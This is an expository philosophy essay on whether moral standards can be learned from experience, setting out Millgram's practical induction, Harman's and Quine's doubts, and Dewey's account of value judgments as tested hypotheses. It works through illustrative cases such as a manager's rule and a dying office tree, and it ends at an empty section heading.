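# Learning moral standards from experience

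## What it means to learn a standard from experience

A standard, or criterion, is a rule or measure for judging which actions, options, lives or institutions are better or worse, such as a doctor's rule about telling patients the truth or a parent's idea of a good childhood. People also give standards up, and they often explain the change by pointing to what happened while they lived by the old one. Some philosophers hold that experience can show a moral standard to be mistaken, much as it can with a belief about the weather. Others hold that experience only teaches people how to meet the standards they have, and that no evidence could support a change in the most basic ones. This disagreement belongs partly to moral epistemology, the study of how anyone could know what is good or right, and partly to the theory of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do.

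### A manager and her rule

A manager might believe that a good manager never overrules her staff. In her first year, the team decides to clear a backlog by working double shifts for a month. She thinks the plan is bad but keeps quiet and lets it go ahead. In the third week, a colleague collapses from exhaustion and is off work for six months. The next year, the team votes to scrap a training scheme that everyone finds tedious. This time she breaks her rule and keeps the scheme. The staff resent it, but they thank her later, when the training has led to better work for several of them.

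Letting the double shifts go ahead was a false positive, something her standard approves that turns out to be bad. Keeping the training scheme was a false negative, something her standard rejects that turns out to be good. Both terms come from testing. In medicine, for example, a false positive is a test result that indicates disease in a healthy person. But a laboratory can check a doubtful blood test against a biopsy, while the manager has no second test that everyone accepts as authoritative. She also found the false positive by following her standard and the false negative by breaking it, so a manager who always followed the standard would not have found the false negative.

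### What experience might have changed

After two years she no longer believes that a good manager never overrules her staff, at least not in the same sense. Several descriptions of what she has learned fit the same events.

She may have changed only her beliefs about what satisfies the standard. In the first year she thought respecting her team meant keeping quiet. Now she sees that a warning would not have overruled anyone, since a team that hears a warning and goes ahead has still decided for itself. She could likewise say that when she set aside the vote on the training scheme, she did not overrule a considered decision by her staff, because the vote was rushed and half the team was away. On this reading her rule is unchanged, and she has learned some facts and which acts fall under the rule.

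Or she may have changed the standard's scope (the range of cases it governs) and its weight (how much it counts when it conflicts with other standards). She might keep the rule for ordinary work but make an exception when someone's health is in danger. She might also decide that the team's wishes count for less against its members' prospects than she had supposed. A revision like this usually draws on something she already cared about. She knew before the collapse that exhaustion is bad for people, but she needed it to see that her rule could conflict with that concern, and perhaps to see which should give way.

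The remaining possibility is that she has changed her ultimate standard. Whether she has depends partly on why she held the rule. If she held it because she thought teams do better work when they run their own affairs, it was a secondary principle, a working rule she accepted because following it tends to satisfy a more basic standard. The two episodes are then evidence about whether it does. If she instead held that good management simply consists in deferring to people's own decisions, whatever the results, that was an ultimate standard, one she did not justify by any further standard. If she now thinks that good management consists in how well the people in her care fare, she has replaced one ultimate standard with another, and she had no further standard by which the old one could fail.

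The dispute is mainly about this last kind of revision. Hardly anyone denies that a person can learn from experience what her rule leads to, or that two things she values conflict. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, illustrates the contrast by imagining that moral argument has ended and everyone agrees that only well-being matters. The remaining work would then be scientific, some of it in economics and some in medicine. He denies that observation could have settled the earlier question of what to pursue, but he accepts that it should constrain and inform the answer.

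It can be hard for others to tell which revision the manager has made, and she may not know herself. It helps to ask what she would have said before the double shifts began. If she would have agreed that working a colleague to exhaustion counts against a way of managing, she has changed where her rule applies because of something she already accepted. If she would sincerely have denied that it counted, she has changed her ultimate standard, and we need to ask whether the events gave her any reason to change it.

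### Change and correction

Standards change for many reasons unrelated to error. The manager could have moved to a firm where managers overrule their staff every day and found after a year that it no longer troubled her. She could have taken her new view from a fashionable book, or her boss could have pressed it on her and hinted at a promotion. In each case she ends up with the same standard as the manager who watched a colleague collapse, and she may hold it just as confidently. So neither the standard's content nor her confidence can show that she has corrected a mistake; that depends on how she came to hold it.

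A sense of having improved morally is also weak evidence of improvement, because people who have changed their standard look back with the new one. Lenman imagines telling Plato and Aristotle about the modern world. Aeroplanes and medicine would impress them, because a person needs to know very little mechanics to know that flying is hard. The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy would not impress them in the same way, since Aristotle approved of slavery and Plato deplored democracy. If slavery and autocracy had spread instead, and people had come to like them more and more, the people at the end of that history would also look back on steady moral progress. Lenman aims this argument at the philosopher Richard Boyd, who holds that the successes of moral inquiry support it much as the successes of science support science. Some moral changes may still have been corrections.

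A correction therefore requires more than a change of standard. First, error must be possible. If "good management" meant whatever the manager approves of at the moment, neither her old standard nor her new one could be mistaken, and she could only change from one to the other. The possibility of error requires only that her present approval does not determine which standard is right. That would be true if, for example, the right standard were the one she would endorse after fuller experience, so error can be possible without moral facts that hold independently of all human concerns.

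Something must also happen that signals the error. For the manager, the signal could be the collapse itself, her regret about it, or the thanks she received a year later.

Finally, she needs a reason to trust the sign, which is the hardest condition to meet. Harman, in *Ethics and observation*, grants that people test principles against particular judgments. The principle that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse looks right when a doctor in an emergency room must choose between treating five patients and treating one who needs all the hospital's resources. It looks plainly wrong when the doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. But the judgment that overturns the principle also needs explaining. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton" has evidence for his theory only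 because the best explanation of his thought includes a real proton. Someone who sees children setting fire to a cat immediately thinks it is wrong, but Harman argues that the observer's upbringing and moral sensibility seem to explain that thought completely.

The manager's regret is open to the same doubt. She may feel responsible whenever somebody gets hurt, in which case she would have felt the same if her rule had been sound and the collapse bad luck. Her staff may have thanked her out of politeness, or because the training taught them to like what they had become. To treat such signs as evidence, she needs some reason to think they would have been absent or weaker if her standard had been right. Harman presents the gap between ethics and science as an apparent one, and he rejects the quick inference from it that nobody has evidence for any moral opinion. He points out that claims about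 the average American citizen never explain what anyone observes about a particular American, yet people can have evidence for them. Whether moral standards have similar indirect support remains open at this point.

### Induction, final ends and instrumentalism

Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general conclusion that they support but do not guarantee. Buckareff gives an example in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of the philosopher's 1997 book. A man has drunk many pints of Guinness, all of them worth drinking, and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. His conclusion is defeasible, meaning that his evidence supports it but further evidence, such as a run of bad pints or a talk with his doctor, could overturn it.

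The manager's position is a little different because her rule contains the word "never", so one genuine exception refutes it as she worded it. But she still has to work out what to believe instead. Perhaps a manager should overrule dangerous plans, or plans made by tired people, or only the plans of this particular team. To choose among these, she has to collect more cases and generalise from them, which is induction again. She could also turn out to be wrong about the exception. If the doctors found that her colleague had a heart condition nobody knew about, the collapse would be much weaker evidence against the rule.

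Few people object to induction about causes, but the word "worth" in the Guinness example is controversial. Buckareff raises the suspicion that the drinker has only predicted from past pints that he will enjoy the next one, and used that prediction to satisfy a desire for beer he already had. If so, he has learned a fact about himself and stout, but nothing new about what is worth having.

Two further terms make the suspicion more precise. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The manager wants the backlog cleared so that orders go out on time, and she wants that so that the firm survives. If she keeps asking herself why, she reaches a final end, perhaps that the people around her should live well. The end a person pursues is distinct from the standard she judges by, but the two are closely related, and someone with that final end will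 probably judge management by it. Instrumentalism is the view that "all practical reasoning consists in choosing means to given ends" (Millgram 1993, *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*).

An instrumentalist can explain much about the manager by saying that she had always wanted a healthy and capable team and learned that leaving it alone is a poor way to get one. An instrumentalist can also allow that her final ends might change over the years, but denies that she could reason her way to such a change from her experience. Millgram thinks this gets adult life wrong. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he objects that instrumentalism treats a thing as important merely because somebody already wants it, as though there were no need to look and see. Buckareff admires the book but is unsure that Millgram has dispelled the suspicion about the Guinness.

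### The central difficulty and four positions

Learning a standard from experience is difficult because calling a result bad already requires a standard. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this point in a 1978 essay, which Alican quotes and defends in *Quine on Ethics*. A scientist can test a prediction against the independent course of nature, but "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". The philosopher Owen Flanagan answered that in ethics, people can observe the consequences of acts. Alican replies that people need values to sort those consequences into good and bad, and that they do not observe those values. Everyone in the office could see that a colleague had collapsed, but a manager who judged everything by whether her staff had made their own decisions could still think she had managed well that month. She may find no mistake if she judges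 the episode by her old standard, but judging it by her new one seems to assume what she was supposed to learn.

There are four main positions on this difficulty. Millgram holds that people learn what matters, and not just how to get it, by generalising from experiences of disappointment and pleasant surprise. He calls this practical induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the American pragmatist John Dewey treated value judgments as provisional hypotheses, which people test by acting on them and seeing whether they value the results as they expected to. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that societies should leave room for experiments in living, in which people try different ways of life so that everyone can see in practice what each is worth. The fourth position, often traced to David Hume, opposes the other three and holds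 that experience teaches only means and applications. Experience can show the manager what her rule leads to and which cases it covers, but whether any of that counts against the rule depends on what she already cared about.

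## Practical induction: learning what matters from how things turn out

Elijah Millgram, a philosopher at the University of Utah, starts with a problem about how people justify their desires. They usually justify one desire by another, but the chain has to end somewhere, and if it ends in a desire that nothing supports, everything resting on that desire looks arbitrary too. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram observes that beliefs face the same threat. Philosophers who are not sceptics rarely conclude that beliefs are arbitrary, partly because people acquire some of them by observation, without inferring them from anything else. He argues that desires have their own counterpart to observation, and that pleasure accompanies it.

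### Michelle and the dying tree

His main example comes from an acquaintance. Michelle worked for a company that supplies and looks after office plants. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she decided to try to save it rather than pay for a new one. She pruned it, cleared away the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found reviving it thrilling.

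Michelle began tending the tree because she thought her job included keeping replacement costs down, not because she enjoyed trees. By the end she wanted to care for trees, and more generally to do work in which she could bring living things back to health. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* treats these as new final ends, and Michelle could give reasons for having them. She also generalised, concluding first that reviving the tree was a pleasure, then that the challenge made it so, and then that her next job should involve treating and nurturing living things. The step about the challenge takes her beyond office plants, but it is also the riskiest, because the thrill might have come from surprise at succeeding or from having saved the firm money. She would need more cases to tell.

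Millgram uses "pleasure" to mean the feeling that a task is going well and that one does not have to force oneself to do it. He distinguishes feelings, which people can have without noticing, from sensations, which they are always aware of. Someone can be depressed without realising it, and Michelle could likewise have noticed only afterwards how much she had enjoyed the work.

### Pat and the restaurants

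Pat was waiting tables in New York while she tried to make a career as a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, soon found things to hate about it, fought with the boss and got fired, and the jobs lasted less and less time. She could no longer pay her rent or run her errands, and she cried all the time. She took this as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, but she took a long time to work out what it was. Eventually she noticed that the parts of her life that were good for her were going well and easily. On the first day of another waitressing job, she quit before she had finished taking an order. She went on to work for an architect and dance in the evenings.

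Pat could tell from her misery that something was wrong, but not what it was. It could have been New York, the dancing or the lack of money, and she had to compare one part of her life with another to find out. She could still have been wrong to blame waitressing, for example if she had just had a run of bad bosses. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* also stresses that Pat describes her choice as one to avoid waitressing, and denies that she gave it up to avoid pain. She was more like someone who takes a toothache as a sign of a bad tooth and sees a dentist than someone who only wants the pain to stop, for whom a painkiller would be enough.

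Both stories are recollections by people who were happy with what they chose. They show how someone could reason from experience to a new end, but they cannot show that such reasoning is generally reliable.

### How pleasure could be evidence

*Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* compares wanting with believing to explain why pleasure should count as evidence at all. Someone who believes there is milk in the refrigerator expects that if she opens the door, she will find herself believing a carton is there. Millgram calls that new belief "rock-bottom", because she does not infer it from other beliefs. It may be wrong, and she may need background knowledge to form it, since a person who had never come across milk cartons would not recognise one. But if somebody doubts the belief, she has no premises to defend it with. Instead, she notices a feeling of conviction that of course the milk is there,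 since she has just looked.

Someone who wants something likewise takes it to be desirable and expects not to be horribly disappointed when she gets it. Pleasure is then the practical counterpart of conviction. It is a judgment, made without inference, that what she is now experiencing is desirable, and displeasure is the judgment that it is undesirable. Both are defeasible. A drug addict takes pleasure in something that is not worth having, much as a magician's audience believes something false on the evidence of its own eyes. Pleasure is also not the only evidence of desirability, because people can infer that something is desirable or have a hunch that it is.

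This lets Millgram answer the complaint that calling a result bad already requires a standard. On his account, the manager's distress at her colleague's collapse can itself be a judgment that the collapse is bad, and she need not derive it from any rule about managing. It can therefore count against the rule she was following at the time. Her distress depends on her upbringing, but recognising a milk carton also depends on what a person has learned. Similarly, Millgram says that he does not infer that he enjoys a painting from his knowledge of its merits, but that he would not enjoy it in the same way without that knowledge.

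The analogy is less convincing about reliability. People can explain why there is usually milk when they see milk, and they can check by pouring some. Millgram makes a good case that pleasure plays the same part in deliberation as conviction does in inquiry, but a badly calibrated signal could play that part too. Harman's doubt about the person who sees the burning cat also applies here, since the manager's upbringing might fully explain her distress. Feelings also adjust to what people are used to.

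A related objection is that people mostly agree about what they observe but not about what they enjoy. Two people who look in the same refrigerator will agree about whether there is milk, but two people who try the same job may disagree about whether it is worth having. Millgram replies that people's observations sometimes differ too. He sees a resemblance to a Picasso in the face of a character in a Pedro Almodóvar film, and he will not insist that people who fail to see it are wrong. His main answer is that different things are desirable for different people, so if pleasure is a reliable sign of what is desirable, it should vary between them, and Michelle's thrill and another gardener's boredom could both be accurate.

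That answer works well for careers. If it covered every disagreement, though, nobody could be mistaken about what is desirable for them, and experience would have no errors to correct. Millgram accepts that some differences in pleasure will not match any difference in what is desirable, but he thinks these disagreements are unlikely to matter very much. That last claim is hard to accept when one person enjoys humiliating others and another hates it.

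He gives a better answer to the objection that pleasure fades with repetition while conviction grows. The twentieth cup of milk is less pleasant than the first, but it is also less desirable, so the judgment is still accurate. He compares this to checking a bank balance when each enquiry costs three dollars. The reported balance falls each time but is always correct.

### Why pleasure need not be the goal

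Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake. Good decisions usually leave people with more pleasure than they would otherwise have had, which counts in its favour. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* answers that inquiry also tends to leave people with more convictions, but they inquire to find the truth, and conviction only guides them towards it. Millgram imagines a woman who knows that she always believes well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men with attaché cases, and who seeks them out to acquire convictions. Once she sees what she is doing, they will find it harder to convince her. Someone who chased pleasures without caring whether their objects were any good would likewise find that the pleasures felt hollow and soon stopped being pleasures.

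The same reasoning counts against utilitarians who want to maximise everyone's pleasure. If pleasure is an estimate of how desirable something is, they are trying to maximise the number and strength of favourable estimates, which is like trying to improve a school by raising its marks.

A hedonist can reply that something can be a signal and also be good or bad in itself. Pain often signals injury, but it would still be bad if people had another way of detecting injuries. Millgram's account also has some trouble explaining simple pleasures. If a man wants chocolate cake for the pleasure of it, and pleasure is finding something desirable, then he seems to want the cake in order to find it desirable. Millgram says the man wants the sensations of eating the cake, which he will find desirable when he has them, but admits that this description is a little forced. Practical induction does not depend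 on settling this dispute, because it needs pleasure to be evidence about other things, whether or not pleasure is also good in itself.

### Did Michelle only learn a means?

An instrumentalist can retell Michelle's story without any new final end. In this version, she had always wanted pleasure, learned that tending trees gives her pleasure, and chose trees as a means to it. The only induction is about causes and effects. Buckareff develops this objection with Harman's principle that we should not attribute a conclusion to practical reasoning when theoretical reasoning (reasoning about what is the case) is enough to reach it.

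Millgram's first reply, in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, is that Michelle does not describe herself this way. She says she wants to tend trees, which she has found pleasant, not that she wants pleasure and gets it from trees. People can be wrong about their own motives, so this is weak evidence. He also argues that "tending trees gives me pleasure" is a fact about Michelle, much as "men with attaché cases convince me" is a fact about their victim, and that it does not guide her choice as "tending trees is desirable" would.

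If Michelle wanted only pleasure, she would have no reason to prefer the trees to a drug that gave her the same thrill. If she would refuse the drug because she wants to see trees recover, caring for trees has become an end for her. Many people who love their work would probably refuse such a drug, so Millgram seems right to reject the version of the story in which she wants only pleasure.

Another possibility is that the experience caused Michelle to have a new desire without giving her a reason for it, as a blow to the head might. Such a desire need not weaken when she learns what caused it. But suppose she learned that her good mood that week had come from a new medicine, and then doubted that caring for trees was worth a career. She would be treating her pleasure as evidence. An instrumentalist who thinks she only wants pleasure would expect the same doubt, but he would also expect her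 to accept the drug. If she would both refuse the drug and reconsider the career after learning about the medicine, practical induction explains her responses better than either alternative.

The instrumentalist could still say that Michelle had always wanted to look after living things and only discovered this at work. Millgram answers that such explanations become emptier as they are stretched to cover more choices. Suppose someone who wants a blender decides to get a food processor instead. The instrumentalist says that she really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. When she drops the food processor and buys expensive spices, he says that she wanted excitement in the kitchen. Eventually he has to say that she wanted happiness, but that desire can't guide her until she has worked out what her happiness would consist in. Millgram thinks that working this out is practical reasoning, and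 that instrumentalism omits it.

Millgram's 1997 book *Practical Induction* adds that the instrumentalist has to find a desire that matches each new prediction. According to Buckareff, Millgram argues that people entering an unfamiliar area of activity do not yet have such desires. Buckareff doubts this reply because at least some of the conclusions Millgram attributes to practical induction look like predictions, which would normally belong to theoretical reasoning. The suggestion that Michelle had the desire all along is also hard to rule out, because wanting to look after living things is much more specific than wanting to be happy.

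### Could an agent do without practical induction?

Chapters three to five of *Practical Induction* argue that anyone who deliberates is entitled to learn what matters from experience. Buckareff considers this the theory's strongest selling point. The argument begins with the question "What should I do?" Asking it is pointless unless someone could act on the answer. Anyone who asks it may therefore assume that she is a unified agent, or at least unified enough for deliberation to be worthwhile.

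Millgram takes unity to be the ability to reconcile one's conflicting concerns, interests and priorities, which requires judgments that connect them. The manager cares about her staff's freedom to decide and about their health, but neither concern settles what she should do when they conflict. She needs a further judgment, perhaps that a month of exhaustion matters more than one overruled vote. Any such judgment has to be defeasible, because another consideration, such as a patient who needs the work finished, might change the answer.

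According to the fourth chapter, practical induction is the only source of these connecting judgments. The reason, as Millgram (2013) briefly puts it in *Segmented Agency*, is that nobody can live by a plan with real content if they chose it without considering experience of the circumstances it covers. The fifth chapter supports the same claim from a designer's point of view. Someone designing an agent to cope with the situations people face could not give it a suitable desire for each one in advance, because many would be new. The agent would have to learn from them what matters. So there can be unified agents only if practical induction works, and someone who is deliberating already assumes that she is one.

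The claim that there is no other source is open to question. A person could settle her conflicts by a fixed ranking adopted from her parents. She would probably do badly when circumstances changed, but she could do badly and still be one agent. An instrumentalist would add that doing "badly" only means failing to get what she already wants.

Needing a method also does not show that the method works. People lost in a cave have to assume that there is a way out, or searching would be pointless, but there may not be one. Millgram claims only that people may rely on practical induction while they deliberate, and the argument supports that more modest claim better than it supports the reliability of pleasure.

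Millgram later changed his mind about how unified people are. In the last chapter of *Practical Induction*, he already allows that people may not be unified over time, though he finds it less plausible that they lack unity at a single moment. In *Segmented Agency*, he argues that human lives normally fall into segments, such as some years as a philosopher and then some as a party journalist, and that different policies govern each. The 1997 argument might survive if it needs unity only within a segment. But Pat needed several jobs to learn what was wrong, and someone who revises her standards as she moves between segments has to carry what she learned in one into the next.

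### Learning from what others report

Nobody has time to try everything, so practical induction has to draw on other people's experience. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram wants an entertaining evening and hears that the mime troupe Mummenschanz is in town. A friend tells him that the performers mime inanimate objects, but Millgram still does not know whether he would be entertained. He can go and see, or he can rely on the friend's experience if the friend tells him that the show is vastly entertaining.

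Millgram uses the example against the philosopher Sarah Broadie, who argued that nobody can infer a specific end from a vague one, because neither facts nor logic supplies the missing premise. He replies that experience supplies it. This is a more modest kind of learning than Michelle's, because he already wanted to be entertained and finds out only what would count as entertainment.

Buckareff reports that the book treats testimony as indispensable and discusses it together with friendship. If different things are desirable for different people, a listener needs some reason to think that what was good for the speaker would also be good for her, and a friend can often judge that better than a stranger can.

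### Entering a new field

Millgram later linked practical induction to an account of what kind of animal humans are. *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers* (2009) contrasts weedy species, which move from one ecological niche to another, with species that are finely adapted to a single niche. Humans, whom he calls serial hyperspecializers, do both, because they adapt by changing their goals, priorities and guidelines instead of their bodies. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he mentions chemists who became organisers on the factory floor. Natural selection could not have given them the right goals in advance, so they had to learn what mattered as they went. Instrumentalism would suit a migrating bird, which needs only a desire to fly south when winter is coming.

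Each field has its own vocabulary and standards, including standards for what counts as a good argument. Millgram's own career is an example. He went into philosophy thinking that its point was to solve problems permanently. He found that other philosophers take every solution apart, but that trying to solve problems and taking apart other people's solutions greatly improved his understanding. His original standard counted work that established no lasting result as a failure. By doing such work, he discovered that this was a false negative, because the work was worthwhile.

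A person who moves between fields cannot easily compare them, because each has its own standards. The economics blog post *Serial hyperspecializers, and how they think* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) quotes Millgram's answer that pleasure and displeasure can guide such moves without a common standard. The chemist can notice that factory work is going well for him without measuring it by the standards of chemistry. But newcomers are the least able to judge whether things are going well. A trainee surgeon may be pleased with her stitches because she has not yet learned what a bad stitch looks like.

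In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to follow his doctoral supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of his career decisions. These policies all count against fleeing, even though the rumours are about what is happening to the people the regime has arrested. His supervisor tells him that times are bound to get better. Millgram thinks the professor should drop these policies, and that doing so could be a clear case of thinking for himself, even though nothing in them gave him a reason to do it. People can be wrong even about what would be a good reason to change their minds. If people could reason only by applying policies they already had, it would be hard to explain how the professor's decision could be his own. Instrumentalists can explain this more easily, because he presumably wanted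 to stay alive all along.

Other philosophers have questioned parts of this account. Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, argues that people are hyperspecializers but not serial ones. This would not completely undermine the case for practical induction, since someone who enters only one specialism still has to learn its standards once. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, support Millgram's basic position but examine how isolated specialists are. Where fields share standards, such as honesty about evidence, newcomers already know some of what they need.

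### Duties to other people

Michelle and Pat were learning how to live their own lives, but many moral standards concern what people owe to others. A person's own pleasure is a much poorer guide to those standards. A manager might enjoy overruling her staff and feel that her work was going very well while they suffered. Their suffering matters to whether her standard is a good one, but she may never experience or even notice it. Pleasure can also mislead someone about a promise, which is still just as binding when it is tedious to keep.

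Millgram's method covers more than self-interest. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* allows that an act can be desirable even if it benefits only other people. In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he treats morality as a special case of practical reasoning and says that people have to find out what morality requires. He compares moral rules to financial regulations that need rewriting as society changes.

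Testimony could help here. The colleague who collapsed can tell the manager what six months of illness were like, which is evidence of how bad the double shifts were for someone else. But to conclude that she owed it to the colleague to object, the manager also has to judge how far she was responsible, and how much one person's health should count against a decision by the whole team.

Guilt might be evidence on these points. Millgram says that real practical observations are richer than a bare judgment that something is desirable, so his theory could be extended to treat guilt as a judgment, made without inference, that one has wronged someone. But the extended theory could not tolerate disagreement here as it does about careers. Suppose two managers let the same double shifts go ahead in the same circumstances, and only one feels guilty when a colleague collapses. Unlike a taste for reviving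 trees, a duty to speak up must apply to both of them or neither, so at least one has misjudged, and we cannot tell which from their feelings alone.

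## Dewey: value judgments as hypotheses tested in conduct

John Dewey (1859–1952) would not have counted either manager's guilt as a judgment. He distinguished valuing, which he also called prizing, from appraisal. People value something when they like it, seek it out or recoil from it, and they can do this without wondering whether they should. They appraise it when they ask whether it deserves that response. Millgram thinks pleasure is a judgment that something is desirable, but for Dewey it is only a sign. To decide how far to trust it, people have to find out what they would have to give up for the thing and what it would lead to.

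For Dewey, valuing shows mainly in behaviour. In a passage McDonald quotes, he measures how much people value an end by the care they take over the means to it, not by what they say about it. By that measure, a manager who often talks about her staff's health but never looks at their hours does not value their health much.

During Dewey's lifetime, the United States changed from a rural society to an urban and industrial one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that traditional morality suited conditions that no longer existed, and that philosophers who searched for one supreme principle were not helping. He instead offered a method for improving value judgments, which he set out chiefly in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the 1932 edition of *Ethics* (written with James Tufts), and *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

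### From a blocked habit to a tested judgment

People do most things out of habit. *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010) gives the example of a parent who always puts her daughter to bed at eight. Once she believes it is eight o'clock, she does it, and no separate desire is needed to explain why. Habits let people act with less attention, so a habit can outlast its purpose without anyone noticing. People usually notice when something gets in the way of the habit. The usual means may run out, changed circumstances may give the habit bad effects, or people with different customs may have to live together.

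The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the next steps with a lactose-intolerant woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it. Her liking for it is a valuing. Then she gets stomach aches and discovers that ice cream causes them. She now has a problem to describe and several possible solutions. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy lactose-free ice cream.

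She tries these out in her head first. *Human Nature and Conduct* describes deliberation as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing courses of action. She can take back an act she has only imagined. In Dewey's account, she reacts now to what she imagines, finding the thought of pills tiresome, for instance, rather than adding up future pleasures and pains. She stops deliberating when nothing she imagines stands in the way of a course of action. Her choice is reasonable if it takes account of all her competing inclinations, rather than letting one, such as a craving for pistachio, crowd out the rest.

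Suppose she concludes that lactose-free ice cream is the best solution. Her value judgment is a prediction that eating it will have certain consequences and that she will value them. Pamental (2000), in *The Structure of Dewey's Scientific Ethics*, emphasises that such a hypothesis must be specific. It must include a situation, an end and an action, so she cannot yet test a bare claim that one thing is better than another.

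She tests her judgment by acting on it, and it can fail in two ways. She may be wrong about the effects, if the new ice cream also upsets her stomach. Or she may be right about the effects but find that she does not value them as she expected, perhaps because the ice cream tastes of chalk. The second kind of failure matters more for learning standards. Suppose the double shifts had gone just as the manager's team hoped, clearing the backlog without making anyone ill. The manager might still have looked round a silent, exhausted office and been unable to think of it as a good month. Her rule would have had the effects she expected, but she would have been wrong to think them worth having. An instrumentalist can reply that she had only mispredicted her own reactions, much as Buckareff suspected that the Guinness drinker had only predicted his.

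A failure can also lead someone to describe the problem differently. A doctor whose treatment does not work may reconsider the diagnosis. If every substitute disappoints the ice-cream eater, she may realise that what she misses is the Sunday walk to the parlour with her sister. If the lactose-free kind turns out well, her liking changes too, because she can now give reasons for it and knows enough about the ice cream's effects to be fairly confident that nothing she learns later will spoil it for her.

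Judgments that pass such tests in many similar cases can support general rules, but Pamental argues that Dewey meant rules of thumb, not universal truths. The manager's rule about never overruling her staff would then summarize past cases and help her notice what matters in the next one. Dewey also treated whole ideals of life as hypotheses that people test by following them. He thought that no single way of life could be best for all times and places, just as no single house could be.

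Dewey also recognised that nobody knows the consequences of what they have not tried. The manager, for example, discovered her rule's false negative only by breaking the rule.

### Setting the weights

On Dewey's view, the manager weighing her staff's freedom against their health works out how much each matters as she decides, rather than applying weights she already had. His example, in the essay *The Logic of Judgments of Practice*, is a man buying a suit.

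The man usually wants his suits cheap and durable and cares little about style. If those priorities were fixed, he could look over the suits in the shop and choose one with little deliberation. But he needs this suit for interviews for a much better-paid job. He may decide that style now matters more than price, because he has to make a good impression. He may expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and buy a suit he will still like then. Or he may think he will wear it only until he gets the job, so durability hardly matters. His old priorities came from different circumstances, and Dewey concludes that he has to set new ones by considering these particular suits and what he will use them for.

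An instrumentalist can easily explain much of this, since the man wants the job and a stylish suit is a means to it. His expected change of taste is harder to explain this way, because he has to decide whether to buy for his present or future tastes, and neither set settles which should count. But it is also unclear that he discovers anything when he decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the weights as up to us to assign, which sounds more like a decision than a finding. Dewey can answer that the decision is still a hypothesis, since the man will wear the suit and find out whether he is glad he bought it. But by then the job may have changed the tastes he judges it by.

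### Means, ends and the threat of a regress

A critic could use both examples to argue that Dewey tests only means. The woman already wanted to avoid stomach aches, and the man already wanted the job. If things are good only because of their consequences, those consequences must be good because of their own consequences, and so on forever unless something is good in itself. Dewey seems either to need an ultimate end that no experience supports or to be an instrumentalist himself.

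Dewey replied that means and ends determine each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. At first, reaching the lake looks like a fixed end, and she only has to choose between jumping and finding a log. But the one log long enough is narrow, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her seriously. She then sees a hungry-looking bear on the other side. Once she knows how she would have to cross and what would happen when she got there, she no longer thinks the lake is worth reaching. Dewey considered it irrational to fix an end before learning what achieving it would involve and what it would lead to, because people cannot judge its worth without knowing both.

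*Human Nature and Conduct* therefore calls ends "terminals of deliberation", points where a person stops deliberating and starts to act. Welchman explains this with a mariner who sees a storm ahead. One port is very safe but would delay him badly and bring financial penalties. Another is less safe but quicker. His home port would also bring penalties, but his crew could see their families. The port he chooses becomes his end, but it is also a means of continuing a voyage that serves other ends. He can compare the ports because they are means as well as ends. With enough time, he could also ask what his ranking shows about his character and whether he likes that character.

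According to Welchman, the storm stops the regress. People deliberate because something has disrupted what they were doing, and they can stop once they have dealt with the disruption. The mariner does not need a theory of the ultimate good to know that his ship is in danger. This need not make him short-sighted, since his present situation includes all his continuing projects, such as his contracts and his crew's welfare.

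Dewey accepts that the walker's change of mind still depends on her wanting not to be injured. Every deliberation reaches a limit in what he calls "the brute act of holding something dear", since a person who cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer any outcome. But the walker can later appraise what she takes for granted today. After years of turning back at ditches, she might conclude that her fear of injury has kept her from reaching too many lakes.

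This is a good answer to the claim that testing requires a fixed final end. Each inquiry has to take something for granted, but it need not be the same thing each time. So a person can have reason to reconsider even a standard she holds without further justification, if living by it damages other things she prizes.

The reply is less effective against the instrumentalist. Whenever the walker revises an end, she relies on something else she cares about at the time, so the instrumentalist can explain the revision by that other concern. The instrumentalist could add G. A. Cohen's argument that principles based on facts ultimately depend on principles that are not. Two people with very different concerns could also examine their own concerns one by one and both be satisfied, yet hold opposite standards. Dewey has shown that any one of a person's standards can be tested against the others, but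 not that the whole set could be wrong.

It is also unclear what the result of a test is. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, quotes Dewey as saying that the fact that something is desired "only raises the question of its desirability". Yet Dewey's tests end with people prizing the results, and it is not obvious why prizing something after a test should settle whether it is desirable if desiring it beforehand did not. Eames argues that Dewey never made the relation between valuing and appraisal clear. If they are separate kinds of experience, Dewey has to explain how the good a person reaches by reflection is connected to the one she started from. If they differ only in degree, readers can take the theory to be a form of subjectivism in which immediate feeling decides everything.

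Dewey eventually said in a footnote that he had separated the two too sharply, and that they are phases of one development. Eames thinks other parts of Dewey's philosophy could supply a fuller answer. Part of that answer is presumably that the ice-cream eater's later liking is better informed than her earlier one, and that she can reopen the question if she learns something new. But an informed liking still depends on the character of the person who has it.

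### Who decides that the problem is solved?

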